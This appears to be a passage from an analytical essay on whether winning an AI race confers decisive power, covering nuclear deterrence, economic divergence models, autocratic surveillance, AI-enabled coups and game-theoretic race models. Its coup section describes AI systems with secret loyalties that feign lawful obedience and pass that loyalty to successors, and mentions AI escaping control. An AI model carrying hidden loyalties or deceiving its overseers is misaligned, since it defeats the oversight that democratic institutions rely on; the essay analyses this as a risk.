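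The defender can respond cheaply by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, burying spare weapons or choosing launcher routes at random, so that no amount of intelligence can predict them. If submarines at sea became easy to find, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer. The shortage of data is a safer basis for this argument than the difficulty of the calculation, because a better method can make a hard calculation easier but can't supply a signal that no sensor picked up.

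Neither Fearon nor Sytsma gives a build time for a network that could track every submarine. It would need sensors across whole oceans and weapons close enough to strike before the submarines moved, so building it in a few years would be fast, even with excellent designs. A defender could put bombers in the air or move launchers within days and build decoys in months. Submarine bases on lakes would take much longer. The danger is greatest if the leader already has most of the sensors and AI suddenly makes them far more useful, because the defender might have very little warning.

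### Missile defence

A shield against missiles would need even more hardware. President Reagan proposed one in 1983, and the United States has still not built one that could stop a full Russian attack. This is partly because the design is difficult, but also because the defender needs many interceptors and sensors, while the attacker can add missiles, decoys and hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably.

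An attacker can also avoid missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and according to Fearon, American work on missile defence appears to have contributed to the decision. The United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, and Russia unveiled Poseidon in 2018, so a new delivery system may take well over a decade to develop. Smuggling small nuclear devices into the defender's cities would be much quicker. Fearon notes that governments fail to stop large quantities of drugs from crossing their borders, and that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

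Rendall and colleagues report the objection that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against treating today's list of countermeasures as complete. Fearon replies that if we allow AI any power consistent with physics, we can imagine endless threats and defend against none of them. Racing would then make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a machine.

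On balance, Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead of months. It is weaker for a lead of ten years in which the leader's factories multiply as fast as its software improves, because the leader could build sensors and interceptors on a scale no defender has faced. The argument also applies only to states with well-protected nuclear weapons. A leader might coerce countries with neither such weapons nor a nuclear ally long before it had a decisive strategic advantage over everyone.

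### New weapons

AI could also help invent weapons or make existing ones far more effective. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia, and Fearon expects the first users of AI-driven weapons to win some similar local advantages. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious defeat for the United States but would not give China control over it.

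An army would still have to make the new weapon in quantity, train with it and adapt its tactics. Fearon therefore thinks AI's largest military effect may be to make arms production more efficient. Defenders could respond with mobile launchers, hidden stocks and controllable mines, many of which they could build while the army was still preparing. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defence once both sides have them, because attackers have to cross open ground.

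Biological weapons need less industry. A leader might hope to design a disease that spared its own people, but Fearon doubts that this would work well, because people vary genetically and immune systems are complex. The countermeasures are vaccines, protective equipment and the threat of retaliation. AI might shorten vaccine design to days, but factories would still have to make the vaccine and clinics would have to deliver it. A pathogen is more plausible as a way to kill many people than as a way to rule the survivors. Fearon worries more about terrorists and laboratory accidents than about states.

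### Outgrowing a rival

A country could also become so rich that its rivals could no longer compete. Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which fades, from a decisive economic advantage, which compounds until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Both might begin with the same six-month lead. Sytsma models three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

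Three loops in the model can turn a temporary lead into a growing one. The first is recursive self-improvement. In the second, wider use yields data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology attracts more use. This second loop can widen a lead even if rivals copy steadily. Let b be how strongly use improves the technology, and r how strongly better technology increases use. Let x and z be the yearly rates at which leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. As long as there are enough chips, a lead grows if b × r is greater than x × z. In one of Sytsma's examples, b and r are both 0.9 and x and z are both 0.2, so b × r is 0.81, x × z is 0.04, and the lead grows. In another, b is 0.05, r is 0.1, and x and z are both 0.25, so b × r is 0.005, x × z is 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

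In the third loop, a richer country buys more chips, uses more AI, learns from that use and becomes richer still. A chip shortage slows the leader but may also protect it, because the follower can't afford to expand as fast. This loop matters for China, whose disadvantage is much larger in chips than in models.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three to 24 months. The two sides converged in about a fifth of them, and the length of the head start barely changed this share. In the rest, it affected how far the two sides diverged. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 53 percent of simulations with a six-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month one. With a gap that large, a leader putting a tenth of its income into hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten.

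These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the strength of the first loop evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, where any positive number means that a technological lead reinforces itself. Five eighths of the simulations therefore started with a self-reinforcing lead, and these accounted for 96 percent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma also assumed that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. The model is best used to identify which loops to watch.

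Even when AI improved itself, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. To reach it in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The follower can invest, copy, buy technology or try to restrict the leader's supplies, but building its own chip factories would take 2.5 to 6.5 years, so acting early matters. In simulations headed for a hundredfold gap, Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure, imposed once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the restrictions prevented the gap in 68 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of cases with it.

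Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to coerce, and Fearon's North Korean example shows why. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. It would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not lead to dominance at all.

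CNAS identifies five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. The last two could easily weaken the leader, since a country might lose power by moving first if its AI escaped control or its workers revolted against automation. The effects of the information mechanism are the hardest to put a limit on. Mass persuasion that worked on whole populations would bypass armies and nuclear weapons, but Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division.

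A follower may also get much of the benefit without inventing anything. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* suggests that being first may not be decisive as frontier models become more accessible. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and China could make the same plan.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Officials often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how appropriate the comparison is. The comparison is useful here because the United States had a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet made, from July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. During those four years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union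 blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States responded with an airlift.

One reason was that the United States had made few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946 and 50 two years later, and its bombers would have had to fly through Soviet air defences to deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon judged that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have advanced into western Europe, where it greatly outnumbered the Western forces. The American monopoly on the bomb was therefore well short of Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage.

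The other reasons were political. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. A few prominent people argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but President Truman did not adopt the idea. In 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 their intelligence analysts judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one within weeks, partly because spies had given its scientists the American design.

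The comparison has limits. A company can copy software almost instantly, while the United States had to make plutonium slowly in a few reactors. An autocratic leader might also have fewer scruples than Truman. On the other hand, today's main rivals all have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in those years. One case isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a large technological lead is enough for domination. Whoever holds the lead also needs enough of the new weapon, a workable plan, and the will to carry it out before the lead ends.

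### Signs to watch for

Sytsma recommends tracking the loops rather than waiting for a capability milestone. This means watching how fast countries put AI to use, how much of the resulting income they spend on hardware, and how much that use improves the models. An assessment also has to include military signs, because a rich country may still be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed one.

| What to watch | Lead becoming decisive | Lead eroding |
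|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Doubling times fall to one or two months and stay there | Progress slows while labs wait for chips or experiments |
| The follower's delay | It grows in months even as the leader speeds up | It shrinks after each jump by the leader |
| Economic growth | The leader grows many percentage points faster each year and spends the gains on more hardware | The follower gets similar gains from copied or cheaper models |
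| Weapons production | New designs reach large numbers of troops within the length of the lead | Designs spend years in testing and procurement |
| Cyber defence | The leader keeps access to a rival's networks after the rival has tried to remove it | Rivals find the same weaknesses and repair them quickly |
| Nuclear forces | The leader can follow every submarine and launcher for months at a time | The rival disperses its weapons and adds decoys faster than the leader adds sensors |

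The first two rows matter most in combination. If progress is fast and the follower stays six months behind, the gap is large but closes once the leader slows. If the delay grows instead, the situation is much more worrying, because the follower may never be able to catch up. The widening gap in benchmark scores during 2026 is not enough to show that the delay is growing.

Outsiders can follow growth, chip purchases and model releases fairly well. They are unlikely to see a breakthrough in codebreaking or submarine tracking, because a country that had one would try hard to hide it. A rival's reaction may be easier to see. If China or Russia suddenly moved its submarines, put more missile launchers on the road or replaced its military communications systems, it might have learned something about the leader's capabilities. It might also be acting only out of fear, and a frightened rival could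 try to sabotage the leader's project before anyone knew whether the lead was decisive.

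## Judging what an autocratic winner could do, and whether a democratic winner would differ

An autocracy that won the race to superintelligence could probably make its rule at home very hard to end. It might also try to rule other countries, but that is much less certain. A democratic winner would probably be safer for everyone else, but only if voters, courts and the legislature still controlled the people in charge of the AI, and racing makes that control harder to keep.

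### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to pass on orders and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. When hard-line Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Refusal can also fail, as it did in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing and the Chinese government sent other units and imprisoned him. Even so, every ruler has to guess how many generals would refuse such an order.

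Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this dependence limits how repressive an autocracy can be, because many people refuse to do certain things to others, and that AI would remove the limit. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought made a similar point in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He said that officials often delay or question legally doubtful surveillance orders, while developers could build AI for "complete obedience". In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to strikes and civil disobedience, since a general strike would no longer stop the economy if AI could do people's jobs.

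An autocrat with advanced AI would still depend on some people. Engineers would have to maintain the systems, and an engineer who could secretly change an AI's instructions would be as dangerous to a ruler as a disloyal commander of the palace guard. Until robots are much better, people would also have to repair the power lines and build the drones. So AI would at first reduce the number of people a ruler needs and give more power to each of those who remain.

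### Amodei's four tools of control

The first tool is surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch some 16 million people, and still could not read everything. Amodei expects a powerful AI to be able to break into most computer systems, read the messages on them and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

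Such a list would contain many mistakes. If one person in 1,000 is organising against the government and the AI judges 99 percent of people correctly, then in a city of a million it will correctly flag 990 organisers and wrongly flag 9,990 other people. A government that respected its citizens' rights could not arrest people on that basis, but a cruel one might accept the errors. Arresting innocent people frightens everyone else, though it also creates new enemies.

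The second tool is automated force. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. A swarm that could defeat the American armed forces would take an enormous industry to build, but a government could control unarmed crowds with far fewer and simpler machines. The domestic danger could therefore arrive years before the international one.

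The evidence is weaker for propaganda, the third tool. Amodei thinks an AI companion that had known someone for years could change most of that person's opinions, and he points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them. Those cases show that AI can strongly influence some people, but not that a government could choose what a whole population believes. An autocracy could more easily control which assistants its citizens may use and what those assistants tell them, as China already does in part through its rules for public chatbots.

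The last tool is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany in the nineteenth century. Such an AI could plan the use of the other three tools and invent new ones. Its advice might help an autocrat more than an elected leader, because an autocrat's subordinates hide bad news out of fear. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and tens of millions of people starved. An honest AI adviser would have caught the false reports, but a ruler who punishes bad news might also train the AI to flatter him.

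### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of whether AI helps an autocracy stay in control are several years old and concern facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government purchases from 2013 to 2019. Those purchases include 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

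Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest, which shows that officials believed it worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether the technology worked. The researchers instead used kinds of weather that make protest more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting, since police cannot affect the weather. They measured how much this weather increased unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, and checked whether the increase was smaller where police already had more AI.

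Protest-friendly weather increased unrest less where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar rise in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. This makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were calmer just because they were better governed.

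Beraja and colleagues also found early signs that AI replaces people. Police departments that bought the systems hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years, companies whose first police contract followed unrest had each produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49 percent, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for commercial customers. Repression therefore funded innovation in this industry, although economists have often expected autocracy to hold innovation back.

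These results are credible, but the effect is modest. In two of the four versions of the main test, the effect of AI alone is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The data also end before police could use language models to read and summarise people's messages. The researchers warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and a smaller rise in protest when the weather favours it falls far short of showing that AI could make a regime impossible to remove.

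Newer research covers more countries but does not measure effects in this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) followed six systems from conception to current use, including number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in Britain, and a predictive policing platform in China. The researchers expected the features that enable repression to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. Police used records that other agencies had collected for other purposes, laws left gaps, staff ignored requirements for human review, and systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups.

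This doesn't mean the six governments are equally repressive, because Sania and colleagues deliberately set aside differences in scale, purpose and impact, and studied only systems with enough public documentation. The more important difference is what citizens can do about the tools. In 2020, after a local man sued, a British court ruled that police in South Wales had used facial recognition unlawfully. A resident of Xinjiang, where the Chinese platform flags people for investigation, has no realistic way to challenge it in court.

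### How tyrannies end

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) what could make a totalitarian government last. He considered succession the main weakness of such governments, because Stalin's and Mao's successors both dismantled much of what they inherited. The table lists succession and three other ways tyrannies have ended.

| Cause | Example | How advanced AI might prevent it |
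|---|---|---|
| Succession | The Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, and China after Mao died in 1976 | New medicine keeps the ruler alive, or AI goes on enforcing the ruler's wishes |
| Revolt | Romania in 1989, when the army changed sides | Surveillance finds the organisers early, and machines do not change sides |
| Military defeat | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A decisive strategic advantage leaves nobody able to invade |
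| Outside competition | Eastern Europe in 1989, where people could see that the West was richer and freer | A world government has no freer neighbour to copy or escape to |

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out how AI could solve the problem of succession in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A ruler would first store a detailed record of their aims, perhaps including an AI that could answer new questions as the ruler would have. The digital record need not decay, because if a bit changes in one of three copies, the other two show what it should be. AI officials would then carry out the aims. They would not grow old, and if one began to drift from its original purpose, the others could compare it with the stored version and reset it. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

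That conclusion holds only if the AI is faithful to its instructions, which no developer can yet guarantee for superintelligence, and the institution is strong enough to defeat every outside challenger. Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on the idea of lock-in, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on the blog Cold Takes, he listed it among the weakest parts of the argument and called the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it is about what would be technically possible. A ruler might still choose to allow change, or might write down the aims incorrectly.

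A regime that removed only some of the four causes would last longer but not forever. Suppose each cause has a 0.5 percent chance of ending a regime in any year. Together they give it an average life of about 50 years. If AI removed three of them, the average would rise to 200 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it.

Permanent rule is therefore much more plausible for a world government than for one country among many. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. The estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. These numbers are one person's guesses, but the reasoning behind the difference is sound and applies to any world government, including one founded by a democracy.

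Amodei describes a less extreme possibility, in which several powers with strong AI divide the world, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None can conquer the others, but each can repress its own people, who have no such AI. Defeat or outside competition could still end such regimes, though slowly if all the large powers were autocratic.

Life under an all-powerful government might be comfortable. If AI made goods extremely cheap, a few rulers with a little goodwill could make everyone rich while giving up little of their own wealth. But nobody could force them to share, and their successors might not have the same goodwill.

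### Repression at home and rule abroad

The evidence so far mostly supports the claim that AI could help a regime repress its own people. The case for racing also depends on a second claim, that the regime would use its advantage to rule other countries. Amodei moves quickly from the first claim to the second, arguing that AI repression combined with military superiority could lead to a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

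Critics object that autocracy describes how a government treats its own citizens, while other countries need to know whether that government is aggressive. Amodei also writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Francisco Franco repressed Spaniards for more than three decades without trying to conquer Europe, while Britain and France held elections at home and ruled huge empires abroad. China claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, but has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

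The best reply is that past restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage. Franco's Spain was too weak to conquer its neighbours, and China has to consider American forces and nuclear weapons. If conquest became easy and safe, a government that had held back out of caution might stop holding back. An autocracy also has a special reason to fear free countries, because exiles can organise there and its own citizens can see that another kind of government works. A regime that wanted to be permanent would want no free countries left for its citizens to compare it with.

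The reply shows that an autocratic winner would be dangerous, but not that it would try to rule the world. If it won, China might take Taiwan, punish foreign critics and sell surveillance systems to friendly dictators, but leave most governments in place. That would be bad for many people, but other states could still compete with China. Estimates of the harm from a Chinese victory should give world rule and this more limited outcome separate probabilities. Part of the reply also applies to democracies, because any winner that feared a rival would soon catch up might decide to disarm it first.

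A democratic lead in AI would help people under Chinese rule only if the winner used it to interfere, because China's police already have facial recognition and don't need the world's best model to run it. Amodei suggests that a coalition of democracies with the strongest AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his essay also favours using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. Leaders in Beijing would reasonably see this as an attempt to dominate them.

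### How a democracy could change by winning

A democratic winner would probably show more restraint, because its leaders expect to leave office, journalists can expose them, and they need the consent of many people who would gain little from ruling the world. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, although it also had too few bombs to be confident of success.

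But elections mainly protect people who can vote in them. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, whose government had taken over a British-owned oil industry. Iranians could not vote in American or British elections. Davidson told Gultasli that the United States might come to control nearly all of the most powerful AI systems, and that access to them could become as essential to a country's security as access to talented people is now. Even allies of the United States would then depend on its goodwill.

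A democracy could also stop being one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors for a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** AI systems obey a president or chief executive instead of the law.
2. **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to obey the law but secretly serve whoever trained them to do so. If such systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
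3. **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking and designing weapons, and nobody outside the group knows what it can do.

A president could tell the armed forces that a rival was only months behind and that there was no time for lengthy safeguards. The new military AI would put the president's commands ahead of the law. AI in government ministries could help monitor and censor opponents. If the president then ignored a court ruling or postponed an election, few people in the chain of command would be left to refuse. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but warns that competition could easily push them to adopt such systems too early.

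A company would more likely use secret loyalty or exclusive access. Its chief executive, or a few engineers, might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and the ministries later bought. Or the company might keep its best system for itself. Davidson points out that software can improve without new data centres, so outsiders might not notice the progress, and a few hundred or a few thousand people could control an enormously powerful technology. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do is illegal, though the law is a weaker obstacle if the government depends on the company's systems to enforce it.

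These scenarios assume AI far more reliable than today's. Autocrats face some of the same dangers. A Chinese leader would have to worry that the army's AI was secretly loyal to someone else, which might be a reason to adopt it slowly. But power in an autocracy is already concentrated, and fewer institutions could stop it from becoming more so. On balance, a democratic winner is the better prospect.

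How much better a democratic victory would be depends on how the race affects the democracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autocratic winner has a 50 percent chance of trying to establish lasting domination and a democratic winner has a 20 percent chance. A democratic victory then lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. If racing weakens the democracy's institutions so much that its figure rises to 35 percent, the benefit falls by half, to 15 points. Many arguments for racing leave out the democracy's figure, in effect setting it at zero and counting the benefit as the full 50 points.

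Speed is one reason racing could raise that figure. Davidson thinks technology and political crises might move ten times faster, so a government that took a day to decide something would in effect be taking ten. Davidson considers it extremely dangerous to respond by giving a single trusted leader the power to act at once, and would prefer to give democratic institutions AI tools that help them negotiate and decide faster, with people still making the final decisions.

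### Which checks would have to survive

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The principle is reasonable, but somebody has to enforce it against the government. A democratic victory would be clearly better than an autocratic one only if at least five things remained true afterwards.

1. The government can lose an election and has to leave office if it does. This rules out using AI for mass propaganda aimed at its own voters, which Amodei calls entirely illegitimate.
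2. Courts and legislators can find out how the government uses AI and can stop it. They would need access to classified projects and strong AI tools of their own.
3. No small group can use force alone. Many people have to agree before autonomous weapons act on a large scale, and the weapons' AI refuses illegal orders whoever gives them.
4. Independent experts can examine both government and company models for hidden loyalties.
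5. Several organisations have access to the best AI. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

Existing American law doesn't guarantee all of these. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but an AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei therefore supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Anthropic's own work shows how hard it is to keep defence separate from domestic policing. The Decoder reports that the company has a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million and supplies its Claude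 models to classified networks through partners including Palantir. Immigration officers use Palantir's products to track down migrants in the United States. The Decoder says this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but warns that such work could strengthen autocracy at home.

Some of the five conditions conflict with keeping a lead. If more organisations have the best AI, spies have more places to steal it from, and if more inspectors see a secret project, more people can leak it. A government that believes it is only months ahead will be tempted to delay the checks until it has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if made before AI progress speeds up. One reason is that nobody knows beforehand who will win, so everyone has some interest in limiting the winner. Outsiders can already see whether a country has passed laws on AI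 surveillance or autonomous weapons, but they have a much harder time telling whose orders a classified military model would follow.

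## Working out when fear of losing makes states race

Fear of losing makes a state race in two situations. In the first, the state thinks the risk of catastrophe is so small that it would do better by racing even if its rival held back. In the second, it would like both sides to hold back but is not sure enough that its rival will. Analysts can put rough numbers on both situations using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Those numbers depend partly on how bad defeat would be, so a government's view of what an autocratic winner would do affects how much trust it needs before holding back.

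### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

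Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ reflects how much skill matters compared with carelessness. When μ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions beats any fully careful rival. When μ is 10, dropping all precautions makes up for only a small difference in skill.

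Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ / (e × n), or at full safety if this is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

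When μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
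|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, but surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can be completely careful.

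There are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Publishing everyone's capabilities can also be safer than letting each team know only its own if skill matters little and enmity is low.

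Later work makes the result about information look less general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that states that learn about a rival's capability may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because a long period of uncertainty about rivals invites miscalculation. Kreps is mainly worried about war, and Armstrong and colleagues about accidents, so both could be right. Openness might make a surprise attack less likely while making two evenly matched developers more careless.

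The main limitation of the 2013 model for a government considering restraint is that no team can decline to build. Teams choose only how carefully to proceed, and one of them always finishes.

### Four outcomes for two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published by Edward Roussel and colleagues in May 2026, presents a model in which countries have the option to pause. The model has two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, and five quantities.

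- **Capability gap (Δ).** This is how far the front-runner is ahead, counting such things as compute, research progress and national wealth. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** The higher this is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.
- **Winner's advantage (W).** A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
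- **Catastrophe risk.** This is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.
- **Cost of catastrophe (C).** Both countries get −C, and C can be greater than 1.

If both countries make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When Δ and σ are both 0.1, this probability is 73 percent. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. When σ is 0.1, its odds are multiplied by about 4.5, which raises an even chance to 82 percent.

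Each country then has two thresholds. Let L be its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to define four "worlds". The table gives the values of C that produce each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1, first for evenly matched countries and then for a front-runner with a gap of 0.2.

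| World | How the countries behave | Countries level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | At least one would race against a pausing rival, and the other races in reply | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
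| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and no other outcome is stable | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Countries can support a moratorium out of self-interest alone. Suppose that the countries are level, and that a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −3. A country that races alone wins 82 percent of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 on average, because it might end in catastrophe. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.33. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5, so a selfish country does better to pause as long as its rival does too.

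A smaller prize makes this easier. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for level countries fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula it works more like luck, since one of the two countries always wins. Describing a government that doubted superintelligence was possible would take a different model.

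Subversion should worry anyone who wants the leading country to slow down by itself. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and 38 percent if it races alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Highly hostile rivals are more dangerous, because a capable laggard may gamble on the technology while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from ordinary people, who chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Falling behind pushed them towards the risky kind. Real governments might be more careful or less, because the danger in the experiment fell on the person who took the risk, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would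 threaten everyone.

Two of the model's assumptions favour a moratorium. The first is that pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, although in reality a paused programme might resume before anyone has solved the problem of control. The second is that racing carries a 15 percent risk, which is a rough figure. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on the 2023 expert survey, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale.

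They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes the signing of the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries in 2023, and that year's American executive order making developers share safety test results. This is weak evidence about what a government would give up to avoid catastrophe, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

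### How much trust restraint needs

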